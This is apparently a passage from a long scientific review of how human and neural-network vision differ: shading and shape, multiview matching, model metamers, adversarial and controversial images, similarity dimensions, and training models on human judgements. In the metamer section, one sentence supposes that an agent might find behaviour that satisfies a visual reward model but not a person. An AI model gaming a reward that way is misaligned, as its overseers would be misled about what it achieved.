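The students knew which cue to name, while the networks just classified the image. This difference can't account for people's lead on shape, because the networks would still score well below 87% if all their texture answers were counted as correct shape answers. A separate flaw is that Cutler and colleagues added up the probabilities of fine classes to get the networks' answers, which favours fish (11 classes) over mugs (one).

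People outscored the networks by 52 points with only the outer contour and by 46 points with shading. Cutler and colleagues infer that the missing shading in earlier tests accounts for part of the networks' texture bias. The networks' scores support this, because shading moved their answers from texture towards shape. The claim that shading brings the networks closer to people has weaker support, because people had only 13 points left to gain. Shading removed about 38% of people's errors and only 17% of the networks' errors, and the gap doesn't shrink on the logit scale that Xu and colleagues use for distortions.

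Most of these networks classified images by shape more often than by texture even without shading, unlike the networks in the original cue-conflict experiment. One likely reason is that the background here is plain black, so the texture covers only the object.

Cutler and colleagues tried to find out whether shading helps because it reveals the solid object or because it makes the picture look more like familiar pictures. They compared typical views, from the front or side, with untypical ones from behind. If an observer uses shading to work out the solid form, it should help most where the outline is uninformative. People showed this pattern, with shading raising their accuracy from 85% to 94% on untypical views and leaving it at 95% on typical ones. The networks gained 12 points on typical views and only 8 on untypical ones, which suggests that they treat shading as one more surface pattern.

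The human results are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem, because people who already score 95% have almost no room to improve. The networks had plenty of room to improve in both conditions, but they still gained less in the one where solid form should matter more.

Cutler and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of the ViT on shaded images. Its accuracy on shaded shapes rose from 62% to over 95%, so its earlier layers already carried the information needed to recognise them. When this retraining used only typical views, untypical views reduced the ViT's accuracy more without shading than with it, as they do for people. But the test included images from the training set, and both sets showed the same 100 objects. The ViT may have learned those objects rather than how to recognise elephants and mugs in general.

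### The same object from another angle

Researchers can also test the perception of three-dimensional form without asking observers to name objects. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called MOCHI, in which each trial has three images. Two show the same object from different angles (A and A′), and the third shows a different object (B). The observer has to find B or, in some trials, match A with A′. The objects include chairs, cars and lamps as well as meaningless computer-generated shapes, so knowing their names is little help.

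The benchmark has over 2,000 sets of images and 35,000 trials from more than 500 people. It rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

People averaged 78%, which corresponds to about 85% correct answers if chance is one in three. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, reached 44%. The best CLIP model reached 33%, and masked autoencoders were at chance. Making DINOv2 thirteen times larger raised its score by only about 11 points.

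Bonnen and colleagues even helped those models by training a small classifier on similar trials to tell "same object" from "different object" using one vector per image. This worked better than measuring the distance between vectors. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may suit DINOv2 better than masked autoencoders.

The researchers suspected that people did better than the models because they took more time. People were slower on the trials that DINOv2 got wrong. Different people also looked at the same parts of an object, and DINOv2's attention did not predict which parts. Consistent with this explanation, people in earlier experiments who saw such images for less than 100 milliseconds did about as well as the models.

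### A network that learned from many views

Two years later, a network matched human performance. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a transformer that learns from sets of images taken from different positions in the same scene. It is trained to predict each camera's position and the depth at each pixel. It has no built-in geometry and no special treatment of objects.

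VGGT has no output for "odd one out", and fitting one to human answers would have made any resemblance to people less interesting. Bonnen and colleagues instead used a number that the network already produces. For every pixel, VGGT outputs a depth and a confidence c in that depth. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = c × e − α × log(c)

where e is the error in the depth (and in how depth changes between neighbouring pixels) and α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, but the second term rewards confidence. The loss is lowest at c = α / e, so the network learns to be confident where it expects small errors. Two views of one object fit together as a single scene, and views of two different objects usually don't. The procedure is therefore:

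1. Run the network on each pair of images: A with A′, A with B, and A′ with B.
2. Average the confidence over the pixels of each pair.
3. Choose the image whose pairs have the lowest confidence.

VGGT was not trained on the task or its images, and its score does not depend on human data. It reached a normalised accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 78.9% for people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The human data came from about 25,000 trials with more than 300 people.

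The same confidence values also predicted which trials people found hard. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by the gap in confidence between the matching pair and the other two pairs. People got 63.0% right in the group with the smallest gap and 92.5% in the group with the largest.

People took about 3.2 seconds to respond on trials that VGGT solved in early layers and up to 4.2 seconds on those it solved in late layers. A trial counted as solved at the earliest of the model's 24 layers where the similarities between images gave the correct answer in that layer and all later ones.

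These correlations are around 0.8, but they are between averages of many trials, which hides most of the variation. After controlling for confidence, the correlation between layer and reaction time was only 0.16. The results also concern difficulty, and don't include the error consistency between VGGT and people or show whether the two pick the same wrong image. Bonnen and colleagues say that the match in timing may reflect shared task demands rather than a shared method.

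Still, the result helps explain the gap found in 2024. VGGT takes its visual features from DINOv2-Large, which scored only 28.5% when the experimenters compared its vectors directly. If those features are enough for VGGT, DINOv2 already captured the necessary detail but lacked a later stage that compares two images point by point, and training that teaches such a comparison. The older tests reduced each image to one vector before comparing them. VGGT also works in a single pass with no eye movements, so extra viewing time can't be the only way to solve these trials. People may well need that time, though, because their vision is sharp only at the centre.

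It is less certain how much the multi-view training contributed to VGGT's accuracy. Bonnen and colleagues tested three other multi-view networks, DUST3R, MAST3R and Pi3, and none reached human accuracy. They also did not compare VGGT with a copy trained on unrelated photographs. In addition, VGGT was trained on exact depths, which children do not receive.

*Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) provides better evidence about training. It trained general-purpose networks on the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks, removing one kind of experience at a time. Shape learning depended on seeing diverse views linked in time, as when someone walks around a chair. ImageNet consists of unrelated still photographs, so it contains no such sequences.

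## Metamers, adversarial images and controversial images

The tests so far use images that experimenters designed to probe a particular difference, such as texture against shape or parts against wholes, so they can only reveal differences that somebody thought to look for. A program can instead use the model's responses to search for images, and it often finds ones that nobody would have thought to draw.

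### How to make a model metamer

The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour vision, where it refers to lights that are physically different but look the same. Pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are metamers because they have the same effect on the eye's three types of colour receptor. Later stages of the visual system cannot recover the difference. Similarly, if two images produce identical activity at one stage of a network that processes images in stages, every later stage must treat them identically.

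Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this fact to show what networks ignore. Their procedure is:

1. Give the network a photograph, say of a cat, and record its activations A at one stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise and record its activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Measure the mismatch, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

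   loss = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

4. Calculate how each pixel would have to change to reduce the loss, and change all the pixels slightly in that direction. The network itself stays fixed. Repeat this for 24,000 steps.
5. Keep the image only if its activations match the photograph's better than chance would allow, judging by a million random pairs of training images, and if the network puts both in the same category.
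6. Ask people what the image shows.

The search starts from noise because an image that started as a photograph of a cat might still show the cat even if the network had done nothing to preserve it. People only have to recognise a cat in the metamer. Requiring them to find the metamer indistinguishable from the photograph would be too strict a test for a network that only learned to name objects.

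### What people see in them

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs in the usual 16 categories. In each experiment, around 20 people did an online version of the Tübingen task, seeing each image for 300 milliseconds.

Metamers from the early stages of a network looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages of all ten standard networks tested. Many of the late metamers look like noise. The ten included the networks then ranked first, second and fourth by Brain-Score, and five trained on datasets larger than ImageNet.

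Networks that learned without labels did no better at the late stages. Neither did networks trained on restyled photographs, despite their higher shape bias.

The result also appears in hearing. Feather and colleagues made metamers of two-second speech clips for two networks that recognise words, then asked people to identify the middle word of each clip from a list of 793. People could identify the words in metamers from the networks' early stages, but those from the late stages sounded like noise.

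This is a serious mismatch under the thin notion of a concept used here, because a network that responds to noise just as it responds to a cat classifies as a cat something that no person would. The mismatch matters less when images come from ordinary cameras, since anyone is unlikely to photograph such noise. It matters more when something is searching for inputs that a model scores highly. For example, an agent might find behaviour that satisfies a visual reward model but not a person.

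Passing the test proves little, since a model that merely copied its input would pass perfectly. A network that fails is discarding information that people need for recognition, but making it discard different information may not be the right remedy. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain might represent an object's pose alongside its identity instead of discarding the pose.

Nobody knows whether people have private metamers, because the search for them needs access to every activation and so can't be run on a person. Feather and colleagues think such blind spots are not inevitable, because some changes to the networks made theirs much smaller.

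### The partial repair

The most effective change was adversarial training. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to a photograph x, chosen to do as much damage as possible to the network's answer:

maximise loss(x + δ, correct label), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Other versions limit the total size of δ instead. Adversarial training computes such perturbations throughout training and teaches the network to label the perturbed images correctly.

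Adversarial training made networks' metamers more recognisable to people in every case that Feather and colleagues tried, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised metamers from late network stages less well than photographs. The test also overstates how recognisable the images are, because people chose from only 16 categories and a vague hint of wings is enough to pick "bird" or "airplane".

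Robustness doesn't seem to be what makes a network's metamers more recognisable, so it isn't enough to conclude that a network has human-like concepts. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that withstood attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but the one that filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal maps had far more recognisable metamers. Recognisability was also unrelated to how well networks handled distorted images, and at most weakly related to how well they predicted brain recordings.

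The reason is that the two tests detect opposite faults. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's response to an image in a way that people ignore, while a metamer differs from the original image in ways that people notice but that don't affect the network's response. Correcting the first fault widens the set of images that the network classifies as cats to include everything people find indistinguishable from a given cat, but it doesn't remove the noise that the network also classifies as a cat.

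### Metamers shared by several models

When a network's metamers look like noise to people, other networks mostly can't recognize them either. Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well people and other networks recognized the same metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network.

This suggests a remedy, which is to match one image to several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tried this by taking ten steps towards matching one network, then ten towards the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. Metamers from the late layers of four CNNs remained recognisable to networks not used to make them. Averaged over all the groups tested, other networks gave the expected label to 42% of late-layer metamers, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments.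 Groups of ordinary transformers did worse. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

However, no people took part, and other networks are a doubtful substitute for them, because people and networks might disagree on the natural-looking images that networks misclassified. "Late" meant 80% of the way through each network, while Feather and colleagues went to the end. An image constrained by four networks can stray less from the original photograph, so some improvement was to be expected whether or not the networks share anything with people.

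### Stretching the image as far as it will go

A metamer search asks for a match and stops when it finds one. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, also push the image away from the original. They pick the network's output unit for a category, such as "cup", and look for an image that meets two goals:

- Stretch: make the activity at some earlier stage as different as possible from the activity that the original image produces.
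- Squeeze: keep the response of the "cup" unit as close as possible to its response to the original.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which generates 50 images at a time by varying the input to an image generator, then builds the next 50 from the best of them. It requires only measured responses, not gradients (how each pixel affects the result), so in principle it would work on a living brain.

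The choice of earlier stage determines what changes in the image. When Tausani and colleagues stretched the pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 categories after seeing each for 50 milliseconds. As with metamers, images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more recognisable overall than images from a standard one. But this advantage shrank with depth, because people recognised the adversarially trained network's images less as the stretched layer got deeper, while the standard network's images were most recognisable at the deepest layer.

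Adversarial training therefore seems to align a network with people mainly on simple changes, such as brightness, and much less on the abstract ones that matter most for a concept, such as which views of a cup still count as a cup. Tests with metamers didn't show this because metamers stay fairly close to the original image, whereas stretching goes to the edge of what the network tolerates.

Caution is needed because the image generator had learned from natural images, so it could hardly produce the noise that makes standard networks do so badly in the metamer test. Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided such help, arguing that it hides the fault being measured. The squeeze also holds only one output unit steady, so another unit might respond even more strongly and the network might not call the image a cup. The pattern may also depend on the kind of adversarial training. When training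 limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, the images stayed recognisable at every depth, although the observers in that case were other networks.

### Letting people steer the search

All these methods search the model first and then test the results on people. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses people's responses to guide the search. The program starts from a photograph and changes it along one direction in the network's activity, which the researchers summarise with Gram matrices, also used in style transfer to capture texture. The participant sees the original and the altered image in random order, then one of them again, and reports which it was. Two correct answers in a row make the next change smaller, and a mistake makes it larger. The changes settle around the size at which the participant is right about 71% of the time, which marks the limit of what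 looks the same to that person.

The experiment tested eight people on image changes whose directions were derived from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They were least sensitive to changes defined by the network's first layer and more sensitive to those defined by deeper layers. Because any step in these directions changes the network's response, Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matches people worst in its early processing.

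Metamers reveal differences that people notice but the network doesn't detect, while this method reveals differences that the network detects but people miss. This result therefore need not contradict the metamer result, in which the late layers fail, even though it sounds like the reverse. It is not very surprising that a first layer detects fine texture that people overlook, especially as the participants always saw the images at least 4 degrees from where they were looking. Gram matrices also discard the position of everything in the image, so the experiment is about the appearance of textures more than the recognition of objects.

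### Do adversarial images fool people?

Adversarial images are the best-known evidence that networks process images differently from people. Researchers disagree about whether people are completely immune to them, and the disagreement covers two quite different kinds of image.

The first kind is the "fooling image", such as a meaningless pattern that a network labels a crossword puzzle. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 of these images, each with the network's label and one chosen at random from the other images' labels. They found that 98% of participants picked the network's label more than half the time, and that for 94% of the images, most participants picked it.

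In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data, ran five new experiments, and found that agreement was much weaker and more variable than these figures suggest. It depended on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose, and there was no agreement for images generated by some well-known methods.

Dujmović and colleagues have the stronger argument. The 98% is a share of participants, not of answers, so someone who agreed with the network on only 26 of 48 images (54%) would count towards it. The random alternatives also make the task easy. People can agree that a chequered pattern is more like a crossword puzzle than a penguin without the pattern fitting their concept of a crossword puzzle. The metamer experiments also support this view, since people choosing among 16 categories showed no reliable pattern in their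 answers to late-stage metamers.

The second kind of image is a real photograph with a small perturbation, and there is better evidence that people are somewhat sensitive to these. Veerabadran and colleagues, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither showed one. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. The effect appeared even when no pixel had changed by more than two of the 256 brightness levels, which is a tiny change but, unlike some perturbations, one that an ordinary display can reproduce.

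Such perturbations can completely change a network's answer, but they only slightly bias people who are forced to choose between two versions of what still looks like the same object. The experiment shows that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same statistics of natural images, but it is weak evidence that they draw the boundary of the category "cat" in the same place.

Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks can have larger effects on people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes work by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations computed on standard networks failed to affect people, while fairly small ones computed on adversarially trained networks significantly disrupted what people saw. This need not contradict Veerabadran and colleagues, since a perturbation too weak to change what someone reports seeing may still affect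 their choice in a close comparison. Tausani and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which perturbations from adversarially trained networks instead made objects easier for people to recognise.

So adversarially trained networks and people share some of the directions in which an image can change from one category to another. Controversial images directly test whether they also share the boundaries between categories.

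### Controversial images

If two models each classify 99% of test images correctly, they can disagree on at most 2% of those images. In an experiment on ordinary photographs, they will therefore give the same answer on nearly all trials, even if they rely on different cues. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network could be more accurate than one that uses the animals' appearance, while being less similar to a person in how it classifies images.

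Their solution is to build images on which the models disagree. For models A and B and the digits 7 and 3, the score of an image is

controversy = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to a 7 being present. If A is 90% sure of a 7 and gives 5% to a 3, while B is 80% sure of a 3 and gives 10% to a 7, the score is 0.80. Taking the minimum means that a high score requires both models to be confident and to contradict each other. The program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score, and Golan and colleagues accepted images that reached 0.75.

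People then judge the image. They can't agree with both models, so every image is evidence against at least one of them. Another advantage over adversarial images is that nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. With an adversarial image, the experimenter has to assume that the perturbation hasn't changed the right answer. If a large perturbation turns a 3 into a 7, a network that classifies it as a 7 is correct.

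Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. A generative model, which learns what each digit looks like and measures how well the image fits each one, predicted their ratings best. Most of the others were discriminative models, which only learn to map images to labels. Images designed to make two discriminative models disagree were often meaningless scribbles that each model confidently classified as a different digit. When the images were designed to make a discriminative model disagree with the generative model, people almost always saw the generative model's digit. In a second experiment, with small photographs of objects, a partly generative model predicted people's answers best. No model fully explained the answers in either experiment.

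The method also works for sets of images. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares six models of how similar faces look. The early layers of different models made much the same predictions for randomly chosen faces, but each model's predictions were clearly distinct for sets chosen to be controversial.

### Robust networks against one another

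The meaningless scribbles are a weakness of the 2019 experiments. A network that has to choose among ten digits has never learned to answer "none of these", so it is a little unfair to judge its concept of a 7 by how it classifies a scribble. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoid this problem by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Their images all contain something like an object, though it is not always easy to name.

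The study compared four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two CNNs and two transformers, using 1,008 images that pairs of networks classified differently. It used eight categories, such as lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people chose between the two categories that the networks had named, with no time limit, and ten of them judged each image.

Each network agreed with participants on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it, about chance level. A participant's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten participants gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only about 50% of the time.

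Average agreement across the four networks would be about 50% however people answered, because the two networks used to make each image always give opposite answers. A person who disagrees with one therefore agrees with the other. The experiment could have shown that one network was closer to people than the others, but it didn't. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who saw the images as one of the networks did, that network scored about 86%. So none of the four has human-like boundaries, but the 50% figure doesn't measure how far their boundaries are from people's.

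A better measure comes from networks that the images did not target:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four networks with people, on images made to target the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further adversarially trained networks with people, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| Average of those 17 with a single person | 67.3% |
| Average between two of those 17 networks | 67.2% |
| Average between two people | 81.3% |

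The 17 networks were not used to make the images, but a 14-point gap between them and people remains. The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary images, because similar networks tend to share weaknesses and the search was for images that confuse this kind of network, not images that divide people. Still, people mostly agreed about these images, and the networks agreed with people no better than they agreed with one another.

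Among the 17 models, neither accuracy nor robustness to attack predicted agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training fixes a network's answer only within a small neighbourhood of each training photograph. It doesn't determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should run in the large space beyond. A generative model could use what it has learned about how lions look to classify images there, and the digit experiments suggest that this helps. No one has yet used controversial images to test whether it also helps with full-sized photographs, even for text-to-image classifiers like Imagen, whose shape bias was as high as people's.

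## Similarity judgements and the dimensions behind them

Two observers could sort every lion and race car into the same categories and still disagree about whether a lion is more like a dolphin or a patch of dry grass. Category labels miss this disagreement because they only record which category an image belongs to. The odd-one-out task can reveal it. An observer sees three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. Two objects count as similar if people tend to pick the third object, whatever it is.

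The third object provides context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which has more in common with milk than a tomato does.

Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Some 12,000 people have given 4.7 million answers, which cover less than half a percent of the triplets, so researchers need a way to predict answers for the rest.

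### From choices to dimensions

The method has several versions. The one called *VICE* (2022) works roughly like this:

1. Give every object a number on each of 150 dimensions. The numbers start out random and can't be negative.
2. Define the similarity S of two objects as their dot product: multiply their numbers on each dimension and add up the results.
3. Predict how likely people are to see objects i and j as the most similar pair in a triplet with k:

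   P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

4. Adjust the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most numbers to zero. Drop the dimensions that hardly any object uses.

Because no number is negative, a dimension can only add to the similarity of two objects. The penalty reflects the idea that a real object has only a few of the possible properties. Both constraints make the dimensions easier to name. Researchers name each dimension by looking for what its highest-scoring objects have in common. Martin Hebart and colleagues derived 66 dimensions from the THINGS choices, with names such as "metallic", "weapon-related" and "valuable or precious".

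Suppose that a lizard, an elephant and a leaf have these numbers on three dimensions, and zeros on all the others:

| | Animal | Plant | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The similarity is 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 for the lizard and the elephant, 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 for the lizard and the leaf, and 0 for the elephant and the leaf. The exponentials of these similarities are 11.0, 2.0 and 1.0, which add up to 14.0. So 11.0 / 14.0, or 79%, of people should pick the leaf as the odd one out, while 14% should pick the elephant and 7% the lizard.

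Removing one dimension at a time shows that this choice depends mainly on "animal". Without "animal", the 79% falls to 25%. It rises to 85% without "green" and stays the same without "plant".

People disagree about many triplets, so even a perfect model of the average person would match only about two thirds of individual answers. Published estimates of this ceiling range from 66.7% to 68.7%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

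### The same task for a network

A network that names objects has no output for "odd one out", so experimenters infer a choice from its vectors. They record the vector for each image, often from the second-to-last layer, and take the two images with the largest dot product as the most similar pair. If those were the lizard and the leaf, the elephant would be the odd one out. The inferred choice may not reflect everything in the vectors, which may contain information about animals that has little effect on a plain dot product.

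*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared many networks in this way. According to the summary by E, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, its main result was that the training data and objective made a large difference, while size and architecture made essentially none. Networks trained on captions or on very large datasets came closest to people. They made almost no errors on triplets where human answers were very consistent, while networks trained on ImageNet still made a substantial number. A large vision transformer trained on JFT, Google's private image collection, was also among the best, so close agreement with people doesn't require training on captions.

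### Visual and semantic dimensions

An accuracy score shows how often a network agrees with people but not why it disagrees. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) therefore extracted dimensions from a network just as they did from people. They computed 20 million choices from VGG-16, using 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, and obtained 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from the human choices. The work comes from Hebart's group and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

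Many of the network's dimensions, such as "food-related", "round" and "green", looked familiar. Hebart recalls in the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* that they at first seemed very similar to the human ones.

Two raters then sorted the dimensions from people and five networks into visual ones (such as "round"), semantic ones (such as "food-related"), mixed and unclear, without knowing which came from people. The human dimensions were mostly semantic. All five networks had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, although this visual bias was smaller in CLIP. Both raters worked in the researchers' laboratory, but Mahner and colleagues also ran a check that didn't rely on the raters. They tried to predict each dimension from word vectors learned from text alone, which should work better for semantic dimensions, and found a similar difference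 between people and networks.

They also tested whether the network's dimensions respond to what their names suggest. For this they needed to score images that were not in the original set, so they fitted a linear regression from VGG-16's second-to-last layer to the 70 dimensions. It explained more than 75% of the variation in every one of them. They then ran three tests:

- Heatmaps marked the parts of a photograph that most affected a dimension.
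- An image generator searched for pictures with the highest possible score on a dimension.
- Edits changed one property at a time. For example, the researchers turned a white toilet black, made bottles more curved and replaced the background of a manhole.

The test results largely fitted the dimensions' names. A problem appeared only when Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. The best pairs had correlations of about 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. Even in a closely matched pair named after animals, some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. A dimension can therefore respond to animals and pass all three tests but still fail to separate animals from other things.

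Across all pairs of objects, the similarities from people and from VGG-16 correlated at 0.55. To see which dimensions decided individual choices, the researchers removed them one at a time for 10 million triplets, as in the lizard example. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for the network. People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

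This is good evidence that such networks relate objects to one another differently from people, but weaker evidence about how people recognise objects. In the odd-one-out task people have time to think about what an object is for, whereas the usual recognition experiments show an image for 200 milliseconds. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that fast human recognition may also rely mainly on visual properties. The wording of the task probably doesn't explain the result, since people gave nearly the same answers whether told to attend to the object or to the whole image.

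### Vision-language models on objects and rocks

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models with and without image input. They collected 4.7 million judgements about the 1,854 THINGS objects and derived 66 dimensions that people could interpret. The dimensions also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that the models with image input agreed better with human choices.

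Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental similarities with human ones but are "not identical". That conclusion is reasonable. The matching number of dimensions adds little support, because it depends partly on the rule for dropping dimensions. Easily named dimensions are also weak evidence, given what Mahner and colleagues found in VGG-16. The match with brain activity is more informative because it doesn't depend on how people name the dimensions.

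A study of rocks makes the comparison dimension by dimension. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 photographs of 30 types of rock. They asked VLMs to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, as people had done in an earlier experiment. Multidimensional scaling then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, so that pairs with lower ratings lay further apart. Such a space has no natural axes, so the researchers rotated and stretched each model's space to fit the human dimensions as well as possible. These are the resulting correlations:

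| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light or dark | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Rough or smooth | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Strength of colour | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Red or green | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
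| Unnamed, possibly shape | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Fitting the axes can't by itself explain correlations this high. Even if each human dimension could be predicted freely from eight random ones, the correlation across 360 rocks would average only about 0.15.

The clear failure is the difference between red and green, on which CLIP and ResNet-50 scored close to zero. GPT-4o also scored low, at 0.32, but this was partly due to the method. When Sanders and colleagues allowed its space ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation rose to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings therefore reflect the difference between red and green, but give it less weight than other properties. Most models matched human judgements of roughness only moderately.

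The VLMs had an advantage over CLIP and ResNet-50 because they processed both rocks in a pair together. For CLIP and ResNet-50, the researchers measured the distance between vectors computed separately for each rock. DINOv2 had the same disadvantage in the tests of three-dimensional form.

Sanders and colleagues also used the spaces to predict how people who had learned ten types of rock would classify 120 photographs. They used an exemplar model, which assumes that people put a rock in the category whose remembered examples it most resembles, with

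similarity = exp(−c × distance)

where c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The space built from human ratings explained 83.5% of the variation in people's answers, GPT-4o's space 89.1%, Qwen's 75.7% and ResNet-50's 55.0%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are a "denoised" version of human perception. This is plausible, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But GPT-4o may also recognise some of the rock types. People in the experiment were learning the correct types, so a space that already separates them would predict their answers well even if it were no closer to how the rocks look to people. GPT-4o's lead almost vanished (92.7% against 92.1%) when the exemplar model got five more human-rated dimensions and could weight each dimension separately.

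### Training on human judgements

If networks relate objects differently from people, researchers can try to train them to relate objects more as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried this with a method called AligNet in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025. They thought that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. A dog and a fish look different but are both animals, and ordinary training gives a network little reason to represent them as similar.

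The 4.7 million human judgements cover only 1,854 images, and training networks directly on them usually made the networks worse at learning new categories. So Muttenthaler and colleagues used the judgements to make a teacher:

1. Take the image-text encoder SigLIP and learn one linear transformation of its vectors that makes its odd-one-out choices as human as possible. The target is the estimated probability of each answer, so the teacher also learns where people are unsure. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
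2. Group the ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's vectors. Draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and let the teacher assign probabilities to the three possible answers.
3. Train other networks (the students) to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

To test the student models, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show three broadly different things, fine triplets show three images from the same category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet. The table gives the percentage agreement with the majority. The figure for "people" compares one person with the other four. The vision transformer (ViT-B) had originally learned from ImageNet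 labels.

| Triplets | People | ViT-B before | Trained by unaligned teacher | Trained by AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9 | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| Fine | 65.9 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| Boundary | 89.2 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 94.0 |

The unaligned teacher is SigLIP without the first step, so comparing the last two columns shows what the human data added. The gain was largest on coarse triplets. For DINOv2, the unaligned teacher lowered coarse agreement from 57.4% to 49.4%, while AligNet raised it to 68.6%. A score above the human one means only that the model predicts the majority choice better than one person does. The boundary triplets favour networks trained on ImageNet labels, since those labels define the boundaries.

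The students also learned new categories better from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons, and they did better on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that often mislead networks. However, most of the gain in learning from one example also appeared with the unaligned teacher, and human data added a small but statistically significant improvement. Accuracy on noisy and blurred images rose slightly on average but fell for the SigLIP students.

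### Imitation or shared concepts

A model fitted to human judgements will agree with similar judgements, so the THINGS score is weak evidence of shared concepts. Agreement on other tasks is more informative. In an older experiment, people arranged pictures on a screen, placing similar objects close together. The correlation between their similarities and the ViT-B's rose from 0.06 to 0.75 after training. The student models also became less certain on triplets that took people longer to judge. On coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and human judging time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In another experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues picked cases where an AligNet student disagreed with a student of the unaligned teacher, and every participant agreed more often with the AligNet student.

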